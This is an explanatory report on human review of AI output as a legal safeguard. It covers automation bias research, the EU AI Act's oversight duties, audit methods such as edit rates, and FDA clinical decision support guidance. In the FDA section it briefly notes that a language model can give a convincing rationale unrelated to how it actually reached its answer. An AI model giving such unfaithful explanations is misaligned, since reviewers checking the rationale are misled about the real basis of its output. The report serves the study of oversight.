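# Human review of AI output as a legal safeguard: automation bias and what edit rates can prove

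## Human review as a safeguard, and the bias that weakens it

Human review of AI output means that a person checks what an AI system has produced before anyone acts on it. For example, a doctor reads an AI-drafted note before it enters the patient's record, or a caseworker looks over a risk score before deciding a claim. It is one form of human oversight, the broader practice of assigning people to monitor an AI system, judge its output and step in when something is wrong. In the European Union's AI Act, data protection law and guidance from health regulators, lawmakers and regulators rely heavily, though in different ways, on people to notice the system's mistakes.

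Human reviewers tend to accept or over-rely on the output of automated systems, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) points out that this is the only psychological bias the AI Act names. The article that makes human review a safeguard therefore also includes a reason to doubt the reviewer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists human-in-the-loop design among the measures that could keep critical functions going when AI systems fail, but notes that little concrete research exists on how well such measures work for AI.

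In a hypothetical hospital, an AI system drafts 10,000 outpatient notes a month from recorded consultations. The clinician who saw the patient reviews the draft, changes whatever needs changing, and signs it. The note enters the record only after she signs, and the next doctor or the pharmacist may then act on it.

Suppose a patient said he had stopped taking his blood thinner, but the draft lists it as a current medicine. If the clinician signs anyway, she makes an error of commission, which means following wrong output despite contradictory evidence, in this case her own memory of the conversation. Suppose the patient also mentioned chest pain on the stairs, but the draft leaves it out. If she doesn't add it because nothing on the screen prompted her, she makes an error of omission. Errors of omission are harder for a reviewer to catch, because she can confirm that every line of the draft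 is true and still not notice what is missing.

### From cockpits to desks

Aviation research identified both kinds of error in the 1990s, when computers were taking over navigation and fault detection in airliners. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots of such aircraft fly scenarios in which they could make each error. They described the bias as the use of automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", meaning that the pilot looks at the computer's answer instead of the instruments.

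Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA's Ames Research Center, describes a simpler experiment that shows how large the effect can be. Eighty undergraduates flew simulated flights on a desktop computer, following a target with a joystick while watching gauges and a map. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and recommended what to do. The experimenters warned this group that the aid could miss events or give faulty information, and that the gauges and the map were always right. Across 100 events, the aid gave no prompt for six and a wrong instruction for another six.

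Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aided group also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, close to two thirds, and nearly a quarter of the group followed all six.

Students who had the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, against about 84 for those without it. A manager who looked only at the average would have seen the improvement and missed the drop in human vigilance when the aid failed. The students guessed that the aid was right a little over 80% of the time, when the true figure was 94%, yet they followed most of its wrong instructions. Doubting a system's overall accuracy does not seem to make people check its individual instructions.

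Skitka considered two explanations. People might see the contrary evidence and discount it because a computer disagrees, or they might never look at it. To test these, Skitka ran three paper-style scenario studies, set in an aeroplane, a car and a nuclear power plant, which showed the computer's recommendation and the gauge readings with equal prominence. Participants showed no systematic preference for the computer, though in two of the scenarios they leaned towards whichever source recommended acting. Skitka concluded that the students at the flight simulator had mostly failed to look at the contrary evidence. That is fairly good news for anyone designing a review process, since it is easier to put evidence where people will see it than to change how they weigh it. On this account, the hospital's clinician would probably correct the blood thinner if the patient's own words sat beside the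 draft, but they are two clicks away, so the clinician may never look at them.

Drawing on work on computer support in health care, Alberdi and colleagues (2009) argue that the word "over-reliance" can itself mislead. It suggests a lax attitude in the user and so steers managers towards training and new procedures, which do not address all the causes.

### What makes people stop looking

No single party controls all of these causes. Laux and Ruschemeier describe automation bias as mainly a matter of misplaced attention, and the factors they list include tiredness, conscientiousness, workload, task complexity, accountability and screen layout. The company that builds the hospital's system decides whether the transcript appears next to the draft, while the hospital sets how many patients a clinician sees in an afternoon and when she is expected to sign her drafts.

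A reliable system can itself make reviewers less careful. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) notes that when a system is reliable, it is rational for people to turn their attention to other tasks. If nothing bad happens for a while, this becomes a habit that psychologists have called "learned carelessness". A clinician who has signed three hundred good drafts in a row has good reason to trust the system, but that trust makes her worse at catching the next bad draft. As a system improves, reviewers may therefore become less likely to catch the errors it still makes. Presentation probably adds to the problem. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a taxonomy of the risks in such joint work, links rubber-stamping to output that seems fluent, confident and objective, and a clinical note drafted in tidy medical prose looks finished.

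Experiments have produced mixed results on whether time pressure makes people rely more on automation. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias among users of AI in pathology, cites some experiments in which people under time limits relied on it more and others in which they relied on it less. In theory, time pressure raises mental load, which pushes people towards the automated answer. Automation bias is therefore plausible in a rushed clinic, but time pressure alone does not prove that it is present.

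The bias is not equally strong everywhere. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used paid online participants on tasks in which they had no stake or knowledge, such as judging whether an offender would reoffend. The other four all used experts on tasks that fitted their work. Some of the bias measured in laboratories may therefore come from participants who have no reason to care about the task, including undergraduates earning course credit. The hospital's clinicians are experts dealing with their own patients, so there is some reason to hope they are less prone to the bias, though no reason to assume they are immune.

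### Justified reliance and algorithm aversion

Accepting an AI system's output can be the right decision. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments and distinguishes reliance from appropriate reliance. A person relies appropriately when she can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and acts on the difference. She over-relies when she accepts incorrect advice and under-relies when she rejects correct advice. Agreement alone does not show which of these is happening. Someone who always follows a highly accurate system will score well but may only be complying.

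If an AI-drafted note is right, a clinician who reads it carefully and one who doesn't read it will both sign it unchanged. Their edits differ only when a draft is wrong.

People can also trust algorithms too little. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, showed that people often choose a human forecaster over a statistical algorithm even after watching the algorithm do better, because they lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human who makes the same mistake. According to *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025), this effect is often stronger among experts in the field, while in other settings people follow advice more readily when they think it comes from an algorithm. The same hospital might therefore employ one doctor who signs every draft and another who rewrites every draft from scratch after finding a single invented symptom. The second doctor's habit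 wastes time and may introduce new mistakes, but it will look like diligence. Laux and Ruschemeier worry that efforts against automation bias could push reviewers into this kind of overcorrection. They also ask whether the two biases might cancel each other out, but nobody seems to know.

### Effective and nominal oversight

A regulator wants the hospital to have effective oversight, meaning oversight that prevents or reduces harm, chiefly because someone catches and corrects errors. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), in *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), defines it in much this way, by its tangible effect on outcomes, and contrasts meaningful involvement with a procedural formality or symbolic gesture. In such nominal oversight, the reviewer approves output without a real check.

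Sterz and colleagues focus instead on the person overseeing the system, and hold that this person is effective if and only if four conditions are met.

The reviewer needs real power to intervene. The paper calls this causal power and warns of "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work, or a workplace where everyone by default ignores what the human does. The hospital would have a pseudo-option if clinicians could correct a note only after the pharmacy had received the uncorrected draft.

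She also needs to know enough about the situation to see that something is wrong and how to correct it. A clinician who signs forty notes at seven in the evening may no longer remember what a patient told her about his medicines at ten that morning, and then she has little to check the draft against.

The third condition is agency. Sterz and colleagues call it self-control, the ability to choose a course of action and carry it through, which includes staying attentive. They give the example of monitoring a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so dull that a normal person's mind cannot help wandering. The EDPS instead stresses whether operators can override the system without fear of consequences from their employer. A hospital could fall short on either attentiveness or freedom to override.

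The last condition is fitting intentions, meaning that the reviewer has to want to reduce the risk. A reviewer can fail this condition without meaning any harm. Sterz and colleagues describe a conflict of roles in a person who both uses the AI system to get her work done and oversees it. The hospital's clinician has this conflict, because the system saves her time only if she checks its drafts quickly. Accountability can help, since people who expect to explain their decisions may pay closer attention, but it can also backfire, since a reviewer who has to file a report after every override may stop overriding. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) applies the four conditions to the design of oversight jobs and notes that designers may be unable to prevent bad intentions, though a motivating and satisfying job makes good ones more likely.

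Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and leave open how much is enough in a given setting. They also argue that the first three conditions are conditions for moral responsibility. If that is right, a hospital that gives its clinicians no time to read the notes cannot fairly treat their signatures as accepting responsibility for the contents. The EDPS similarly argues against using operators as scapegoats when a system fails.

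### Why monitors turn to edit rates

An inspector can check whether the edit button works, whether the transcript is available, and how many notes each clinician signs per hour. Clinicians' attention and intentions are harder to inspect, and a signature looks the same whether or not anyone read the note.

The logs are appealing because they can be analyzed without taking any clinician's time. The hospital's software already stores each draft and each signed note, so a short program can compare them for all 10,000 notes and compute the edit rate, the share of drafts that reviewers change before approval. Having a second clinician spend just one minute on each note would take about 167 hours a month. The logs also cover many decisions, which matters because, as Laux and Ruschemeier observe, a single decision will rarely show that automation bias was at work. They add that re-running a review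 process as an experiment after the fact is likely to cost too much, and suggest that experts could instead go through records, such as the time stamps on decisions.

An external audit cited by the EDPS found that police officers followed the recommendations of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases. The EDPS says this may reflect trust in the tool, but thinks it also calls the officers' independent judgement into question. The percentage alone cannot show which interpretation is right.

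A high edit rate would also be ambiguous. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey reported in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* that people are more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its output, even slightly. Some of the hospital's edits may therefore come from clinicians wanting some control over the note, even when the draft has no errors.

The hospital can easily count how many of last month's drafts its clinicians changed. Its regulator wants to know whether the clinicians really checked those drafts. Can the number of changed drafts show whether they did?

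## What the EU AI Act requires of providers and deployers

Whether an edit rate is sufficient proof depends on what the law requires someone to prove. The EU AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, covers both human review and automation bias. Its rules on human oversight apply only to high-risk AI systems and place duties on both the provider, which develops a system and places it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. In the running example, these are the software company and the hospital, respectively.

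Plenty of drafting tools are not high-risk at all, so the hospital should settle that before anything else.

### When a drafting tool is high-risk

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published on 19 May 2026, describe two ways an AI system can be classed as high-risk. The first is through Annex III of the Act, a closed list of uses in eight areas, such as employment, policing and access to essential public services. The second is through EU product law, which includes the law on medical devices. The system must be a product covered by one of the laws in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product, and the product must also require assessment by an outside body.

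On both routes, a great deal depends on the intended purpose, meaning the use that the provider describes in its instructions, technical documentation and sales material. The hospital can therefore begin with the brochure. The same text generator may be high-risk or not, depending on what it drafts. On a plain reading of the Act, some typical cases come out like this:

| What the tool does | Where it falls | Probable class |
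|---|---|---|
| Drafts outpatient notes from a recording | On neither route, if it is not a medical device | Not high-risk |
| Drafts notes and proposes a diagnosis or treatment | Medical device law | High-risk, if an outside body must assess the device |
| Drafts notes and ranks emergency patients by urgency | Annex III, emergency triage | High-risk |
| Drafts a recommendation on a claim for a public benefit | Annex III, essential public services | High-risk |
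| Sorts incoming benefit claims by type of form | Annex III, with a possible exemption | Not high-risk, if the exemption applies |

The top row reflects the scope of the safety test, which covers only components of products that the Annex I laws already regulate. A stand-alone note writer that is neither a medical device nor part of one falls outside the test, even though a wrong medicine list can kill someone. Within the regulated products, the test is fairly strict. The European Commission gives the example of software that makes a household gas appliance burn more efficiently. Efficiency is not a safety function, but the software still counts as a safety component if its failure could produce carbon monoxide.

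The hospital's system, as described so far, is therefore probably not high-risk, in which case the Act's duties on oversight and automation bias do not apply to it. A general duty to support staff's "AI literacy" still applies, though lawmakers softened it in 2026. Providers and deployers must take measures to develop that literacy, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

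Suppose the company releases a version that also proposes a diagnosis and a treatment plan, and the hospital buys it. EU device law generally requires an outside assessment of software that informs diagnosis or treatment decisions, so the new version would probably be high-risk under the AI Act.

A tool can also enter the high-risk class without a new feature. If a company markets an assistant for practically any task and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission would treat those uses as part of its intended purpose. A disclaimer in the terms of service won't help if the company's own examples promote the excluded use. Splitting a system into harmless-looking modules won't help either, because the Commission would assess them in combination. If the hospital began using the plain note writer to rank emergency patients, it would change the tool's intended purpose,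 and the Act could then treat the hospital as the provider, with all of a provider's obligations.

### A reviewer does not take a system out of the class

According to the European Commission's draft, a provider cannot avoid the high-risk class by having a clinician sign every note. The class depends on what a system is for, and a reviewer doesn't change that. The Act also requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so it would be strange if promising oversight exempted a system from that requirement.

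Under Article 6(3), an Annex III system is exempt from high-risk classification if it poses no significant risk of harm. Slaughter and May's *A look at the Annex 1 and 3 EU AI Act guidelines* lists four grounds for the exemption: the system performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of a completed human activity, detects patterns in decisions without replacing human assessment, or does preparatory work. A system that profiles people cannot use the exemption. Neither can the hospital's new version, because it is classified as high-risk through product law, not Annex III.

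The reviewer's role matters here only as evidence of how limited the system's task is. In a benefits office, a caseworker might write a decision letter and then use software to tidy the grammar, which improves completed human work. If the software writes the letter first, as most drafting tools do, and the caseworker corrects it, there is no completed human work to improve, and the provider cannot rely on that ground.

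Laux and Ruschemeier see a gap in this arrangement. A system that only supports a human decision can still strongly influence it if the human over-relies on the system. Providers also judge for themselves whether they qualify for the exemption, with no prior review by an authority. Those that decide they qualify thereby avoid the duty on automation bias, which covers only high-risk systems. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest making providers check their safeguards against that duty before claiming the exemption. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026), a law-firm commentary on the Commission's draft, notes that the four grounds should be interpreted narrowly. That should shrink the gap, though providers would still be assessing themselves.

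The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation of the Act. According to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026*, the consultation closed on 23 July 2026 and the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year. The final version does not seem to have appeared by early December, so a provider that classifies a product now should expect to check the classification again.

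### When the duties begin

None of the oversight duties for high-risk systems applies yet. They were due in August 2026 for Annex III systems and August 2027 for systems in regulated products. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Lawmakers delayed the duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service last updated on 21 October 2026, gives the same dates.

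The hospital's new version falls under the August 2028 date, but the duties may reach it later. Systems already on the market before the cut-off have a grace period until their design changes significantly. This covers a whole type and model, so a company that lawfully sold one unit in time can go on selling identical ones. Drafting software changes often, so when the duties begin will depend largely on which updates count as significant. For systems intended for public authorities, both provider and deployer must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design hasn't changed significantly.

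The Omnibus could also reduce the duties themselves. A new provision allows the Commission to limit Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 for regulated products where sector law already gives equal or better protection. The Commission must specify those cases by 2 August 2027. The provision covers Article 14, on human oversight, but not Article 26, which contains the hospital's own duties.

### Article 14, paragraph by paragraph

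The Omnibus did not change the wording of Article 14. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, in five paragraphs.

Under paragraph 1, the provider must design a high-risk system, including suitable interface tools, so that people can "effectively" oversee it while it is in use. Much of the later argument about proof depends on the word "effectively".

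Under paragraph 2, the purpose of human oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, especially those that persist after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. The clinician is therefore meant to catch errors that testing did not remove. The paragraph covers reasonably foreseeable misuse as well as proper use. Signing drafts unread is arguably such misuse, because a company that sells a time-saving tool to busy doctors can expect some of them to do it.

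Paragraph 3 requires measures proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider can build them in or identify them for the deployer to carry out. Displaying the transcript next to the draft would be a built-in measure. The hospital would enforce a limit on how many notes a clinician signs in one sitting, but the provider would have to identify that measure before the sale.

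Paragraph 4 requires the provider to enable the reviewer, "as appropriate and proportionate", to understand what the system can and cannot do, monitor it for anomalies, and interpret its output correctly. The reviewer must also be free to ignore, override or reverse that output, or not to use the system at all, and must be able to stop it safely. Of the four conditions set out by Sterz and colleagues, the list covers power and knowledge well, but it does not address whether the reviewer wants to find errors. This omission is perhaps fair, since a provider can do little about the reviewer's motivation.

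Point (b) of this paragraph covers automation bias. The provider must enable reviewers "to remain aware" that they may accept the system's output automatically or trust it too much. The point applies in particular to systems that supply information or recommendations for human decisions, a description that fits a system that drafts notes and proposes treatments.

This duty is weaker than it may seem, because the provider has to enable awareness of the bias but the text contains no separate duty to reduce it. The awareness concerns a general tendency, so a clinician could know that people over-rely on computers and still fail to notice when she does it herself. A warning of roughly this kind had little effect on the students in Skitka's flight simulator experiment.

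The word "remain" does add something, because one slide in an induction course is unlikely to keep reviewers aware of automation bias three hundred drafts later. A provider that takes the word seriously would build reminders into the daily work. Laux and Ruschemeier found no other EU duty to make people aware of their own cognitive biases, and so no precedent for what would satisfy this one. The closest examples they cite are efforts to reduce racial and gender bias in courts, mainly American ones. Suggestions for courts include on-screen prompts, a slower pace, simpler tasks and a record of past decisions.

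The drafting history also does little to clarify the phrase, which was already in the Commission's proposal of April 2021. An opinion of the European Parliament explained the worry at more length. It cited experiments in which AI took on more than the supporting role its designers had intended, and called for safe design and proper training to overcome the bias. The recitals of the final Act, which set out its reasons, omit that explanation.

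Paragraph 5 applies only to remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on a camera feed against a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement where they consider it disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, areas where a false match can seriously harm a person. Article 14 doesn't prescribe a number of reviewers anywhere else, so one is enough for the hospital's notes.

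### What the hospital itself must do

According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the hospital, as deployer, must follow the system's instructions for use and assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Competence is easy to show for a doctor who is reviewing notes of her own consultations, but support is harder to show because the Act does not define it. It would be hard to argue that a clinician with twenty minutes to review forty notes has the support she needs, but the article sets no figure for time or workload and expressly leaves the hospital free to organise its own resources.

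The hospital must also monitor how the system operates and pass relevant information to the provider. If it has reason to think that the system may present a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the supervising authority without undue delay. After a serious incident, it must notify the provider immediately, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. If the hospital tests its clinicians and finds that they miss most wrong medicine lists, these duties may require it to act on the result. Article 26 does not expressly require such a test, and a manager who foresees having to act might prefer not to run one.

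As an employer, the hospital must tell affected staff and their representatives about the system before introducing it. This article does not require it to tell patients, because that duty covers only Annex III systems that make or assist decisions about people.

### Records and fines

Proving that oversight took place requires records. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to log events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that providers and deployers can spot risks and monitor operation. For remote biometric identification, the log must identify the people who verified a match, but the article has no such rule for other systems. A hospital's log could therefore comply with the Act even if it recorded the software's output but very little of what the clinician did with it.

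The provider and the hospital must each keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. At 10,000 notes a month, six months of logs cover 60,000 drafts. The hospital can count edits from the logs if they include both the drafts and the signed versions. If they hold only technical events, it needs to get the texts from somewhere else.

Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on how its system performs after sale, including data from deployers. The Commission was to set a binding template for the monitoring plan, but the Omnibus replaced this with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027. The guidance could recommend measuring how reviewers respond to output, but the Act does not require the Commission to include this.

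Article 99 allows providers and deployers that fail in their duties to be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for smaller companies. Each member state decides to what extent its public bodies can be fined, so a public hospital's exposure varies by country. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a provider that neglects the awareness duty could face such a fine, but they doubt that the neglect will be easy to prove.

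### Who answers for the bias, and how anyone could prove it

Laux and Ruschemeier point out that Article 14 places the duty concerning awareness of automation bias on the provider, in line with European product safety law, which regulates whoever makes the product. But the bias occurs where the deployer uses the system, and the deployer controls many of its causes, such as workload. Article 26, which sets out deployers' duties, does not mention automation bias.

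They try to close the gap by arguing that if lawmakers thought automation bias important enough to name, the "competence, training and support" in Article 26 should include help in resisting it, at least as far as the deployer controls its causes. They consider this reading possible and plausible. It makes practical sense but seems a weaker basis for a fine, since the hospital could reply that Article 26 is a detailed list and that lawmakers could have included this duty if they wanted it.

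A lack of awareness would also be hard to prove. Awareness is a state of mind, so a court would probably have to infer its absence from biased behaviour, which a single decision rarely shows. If a clinician signs one note with the wrong medicine in it, she may have over-relied on the draft, misheard the patient or been interrupted. Researchers might one day develop a standard test for susceptibility to automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier cite the Implicit Association Test, which aims to measure unconscious bias, as a warning, because psychologists still dispute how well it predicts behaviour. For now, Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to depend on expert witnesses.

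Even an expert needs to know what the right decision would have been. Laux and Ruschemeier borrow an example from recruitment. A provider states that its system is fair if it selects every group at no less than 80% of the rate of the most successful group. Ten men and ten women apply, and the system selects four men and three women. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the system fails the provider's test, although selecting one more woman would have made the rates equal. A human overseer may reasonably decide that nothing unfair happened, and EU discrimination law relies more on context than on such ratios. If she accepts the result, it is hard to tell whether she used her judgement or deferred to the system.

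The hospital is partly better off in this respect, because the recording will show whether the patient said he had stopped his blood thinner. But two careful doctors could disagree about whether a passing remark about poor sleep belonged in the note. Any measure of missed errors will therefore be more reliable for the blood thinner than for the remark about sleep.

### Is effectiveness the legal standard?

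Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a provider does not fulfil its duty merely by displaying a warning about automation bias. Article 14 requires *effective* oversight, so in their view the measures must be judged by their effectiveness, and a warning is insufficient if it makes nobody aware of the bias.

The article's structure gives them some support. The list in paragraph 4, which includes the point on automation bias, exists "for the purpose of implementing" the earlier paragraphs, and the first of those requires that people can effectively oversee the system. It would be odd to satisfy the list in a way that defeats that purpose.

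The rest of the wording does not guarantee that reviewers will catch any given share of errors. Paragraph 1 is about whether people *can* oversee the system effectively, which may be possible even if a particular hospital fails to do so. Paragraph 2 describes what oversight "shall aim" to do. Paragraph 4 is about enabling reviewers, and only as far as is appropriate and proportionate.

Article 14 is probably best read as requiring more than a warning but less than a guaranteed result. On this reading, the provider must supply a system whose errors competent reviewers can notice and correct under the conditions the provider recommends. This can be tested, for example by giving trained clinicians adequate time to check medicine lists. If they still miss most of the wrong lists, the provider may not have met Article 14. If they catch them in the test but miss them on an overloaded ward, the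 question becomes whether the hospital has met Article 26. The Court of Justice has not ruled on the point, so this reading is still an argument about the Act's wording.

Meeting Articles 14 and 26 would not show that the hospital complies with data protection law, which has its own test of whether a human really made the decision.

### Checklists, forced errors and unfinished standards

The position paper *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two extremes in how an inspector could test compliance. One is a checklist, with items such as whether the overseer has had training and been told about over-reliance, and whether there is a stop button. The hospital could tick every box in an afternoon without learning whether its clinicians would notice the blood thinner.

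The approach at the other end is an empirical test, in which overseers work with the system for a set time while researchers record whether they detect faulty output and override it correctly. Researchers can also compare two designs, such as different ways of explaining the output. This gets much closer to the purpose of Article 14, but it requires money and people who know how to run experiments, and the results may not apply to other workplaces. Nobody has settled how often to repeat such a test, and a software update or a change of staff could make the old result outdated.

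Langer and colleagues suggest combining a checklist with empirical testing, using a test where the checklist leaves doubt. But a checklist can leave no doubt and still be wrong, because it tends to record whether a safeguard exists, not whether it works. For a system that proposes treatments, it seems safer to run at least a small test even when every box is ticked. Langer and colleagues also warn that without concrete standards almost any arrangement could pass as compliant, since an organisation can always explain afterwards why its approach was the best available.

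In a non-binding guide, Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), recommends that providers address automation bias by building in a "forced error" mode, in which the system deliberately produces some wrong output so that the deployer can see how people respond. In the guide's example, a system that manages an insulin pump proposes an unsuitable dose, and the doctor has to spot the mistake, mark it and enter the right dose. The hospital could do the same with a recorded consultation in which an actor says he has stopped his blood thinner but the draft still lists it.

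AESIA restricts this mode to test environments, because a deliberate error in live use could become a real one. The deployer would use it before launch and again as training. The restriction is sensible, but clinicians who know they are in an exercise may well read more carefully than they normally do. The guide also doesn't specify how many errors to include or set a pass mark, so a deployer could follow the advice even if half its doctors missed the errors.

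Formal standards may eventually supply some of the missing detail. Once the EU has published a harmonised standard's reference in its Official Journal, the Act presumes that a high-risk system conforming to that standard meets the requirements it covers. According to the European Parliament's research service, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one such standard, on quality management, and the rest were still in development. AESIA's guide points to a draft, prEN 18229-1, that covers logging, transparency and human oversight. The draft is not binding and can change before publication, but providers preparing for 2028 have good reason to follow its progress.

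Articles 12, 14, 26 and 72 do not require anyone to calculate an edit rate or an override rate, and the AESIA guide does not recommend doing so. The guide's closest advice is that the system record, for each case, what it proposed and what the responsible person finally did. A hospital that follows this advice can calculate its edit rate, and may well do so as part of its duty to monitor. But the Act sets no threshold for that rate, so a hospital could be complying with the Act or breaking it whether its clinicians change 2% of drafts or 60%.

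## What health regulators expect of the reviewing clinician

Under the EU AI Act, having a clinician review its output does not take software out of the high-risk class. In the US, by contrast, software can fall outside medical device regulation partly because a clinician can check its recommendations for herself.

Suppose the hospital were in the United States and wanted the version of its drafting system that also proposes a diagnosis and a treatment plan. US law generally treats software for diagnosis or treatment as a medical device, but Congress made several exceptions in the 21st Century Cures Act in December 2016. One covers some clinical decision support (CDS), software that helps health professionals make decisions about a patient's care. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, explains how it interprets that exception in *Clinical Decision Support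 Software* (2026). The FDA issued this guidance on 6 January and replaced it with a corrected version on 29 January. The guidance is not binding, so developers can take another approach that satisfies the statute.

### The four criteria

FDA calls the exempt software Non-Device CDS. To qualify, software must meet four criteria at once, and all four concern what its developer intends it to do:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
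2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information about a patient, or other medical information such as clinical guidelines.
3. It supports health professionals, or gives them recommendations, in preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for its recommendations independently, so that the developer does not intend her to rely primarily on any of them when she decides on a patient's diagnosis or treatment.

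The first two criteria mostly sort software by its input. One blood glucose result from the laboratory is medical information, but a stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor is a pattern, and software that analyses it is a device. The hospital's system takes in a recorded conversation, which is a harder case. FDA treats software that diagnoses bronchitis from the sound of a cough as a device. An FDA official said at a town hall on 11 March that software looking for mental illness in a person's voice would probably fail the criteria too (*Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, town hall transcript, 2026). A system that uses only the words spoken is presumably less likely to count as a device, but the guidance has no example of one.

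Under the third criterion, FDA accepts software that offers a clinician options, such as a ranked list of treatments for an irregular heartbeat. Software that gives one specific answer fails, because FDA regards it as directing the clinician's judgement. Since January 2026, though, FDA has said it does not intend to enforce device requirements against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, a policy known as enforcement discretion. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), a law firm's commentary, describes single-recommendation software as now eligible to be Non-Device CDS. Another firm's analysis, Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), is more exact. FDA has not changed its reading of the statute, so the software is still legally a device, and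 FDA has only chosen not to enforce the requirements. It could reverse that choice by revising the guidance.

Covington also notes that FDA does not explain how a developer should decide when only one recommendation is "clinically appropriate". This omission is a problem for the hospital's system, which would propose treatments for hundreds of conditions, some with one sensible option and many with several. FDA offers some guidance in an example of diagnostic software that may list several possibilities, or only one when the alternatives are highly improbable. FDA would leave that software alone too.

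### What the clinician must be able to review

The fourth criterion comes closest to human oversight. FDA interprets it to mean that clinicians should have enough information to form their own judgement, and should rely on that judgement. They may still follow the software's recommendation, as long as the developer does not intend it to be the main basis for their decision. The guidance has no measure of how much reliance is too much.

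It does recommend what to show the clinician. The software or its labelling should identify the intended use, professional users and patients. It should list the medical information the software needs, how to obtain it and what quality it must have. It should also describe in plain language how the developer built and validated the algorithm, including the data behind it and the results of clinical studies, so that a clinician can judge whether it suits her patients. With each recommendation, she should see the relevant facts about the patient and any gaps in them.

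If the hospital's system proposed restarting a patient's blood thinner, for example, the clinician should be able to see which guideline it applied, that the patient said he had stopped the drug, and that the record contained no recent kidney test. The 2026 version adds that developers should put the details that matter most to the decision first, to avoid overloading the clinician.

Two of FDA's examples show how this information affects whether a product is classed as a device. One product ranks cancer drugs for a patient by analysing a database of clinical studies. It identifies the full study reports, summarises the strength of each study, points out the studies that best match the patient and lists the drugs' warnings. FDA accepts that a clinician can review its recommendations independently. Another product, which FDA classes as a device, ranks depression treatments in much the same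 way but doesn't provide the full reports, identify the best-matching studies or list the warnings.

In both examples, FDA specifies that the clinician "is expected to have sufficient time and training" to assess the studies, which is an assumption about the intended user. Reading even a few full study reports could take an afternoon, when the hospital's clinicians are seeing patients.

At the town hall, FDA said that software built on large language models, the kind of AI behind most drafting tools, may also meet the criterion if it sufficiently enables a clinician to review the basis for its recommendations. The developer has to work out how to enable that review, which is hard because a language model can produce a convincing rationale that had little to do with how it reached its answer. A clinician who checks the rationale may therefore not be checking the actual basis for the recommendation.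 Covington complains that FDA announced the guidance as focused on AI but did not directly address how AI products could meet the criteria.

Clinicians who can review the basis for an AI output may not do so. The students in Skitka's flight simulator had accurate gauges in front of them and often didn't check them.

FDA comes closest to addressing this problem in one sentence of the guidance, which was already in the 2022 version: "In some cases, developers may need to perform usability testing" to evaluate whether they meet the criterion. When asked at the town hall what kind of testing would be enough, the FDA official said the agency had no specific recommendations but might request information on usability testing if there was a question about whether a product met the criterion. A developer could therefore test whether clinicians can find the source of a recommendation, whether they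 understand it, or whether they notice when the recommendation is wrong. Only the last test would provide much evidence about automation bias, and FDA doesn't specify it.

### How FDA uses automation bias

The FDA defines automation bias as "the propensity of humans to over-rely on a suggestion from an automated system". Like the aviation researchers, it mentions both errors of commission and errors of omission. It adds that the bias increases in urgent situations, because the user doesn't have enough time to consider other information.

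Software for time-critical decisions therefore fails the fourth criterion, however well it displays its reasoning. An alarm that warns staff of a possible stroke or sepsis is a device. But FDA has not defined "time-critical". Cooley gives a response within 24 hours as an example of what FDA would regulate, while the official at the town hall said that software predicting harm within 24 hours does not necessarily fail. Whether software fails depends on whether the clinician has time to consider the basis for the recommendation, not simply on whether it is used in an intensive care unit.

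In FDA's examples, time is short because of the patient's condition. A clinician with twenty minutes to review forty outpatient notes has thirty seconds for each, which may be less than a colleague gets in an emergency. But her decisions are not medically urgent, so the hospital's scheduling would probably not make its software a medical device.

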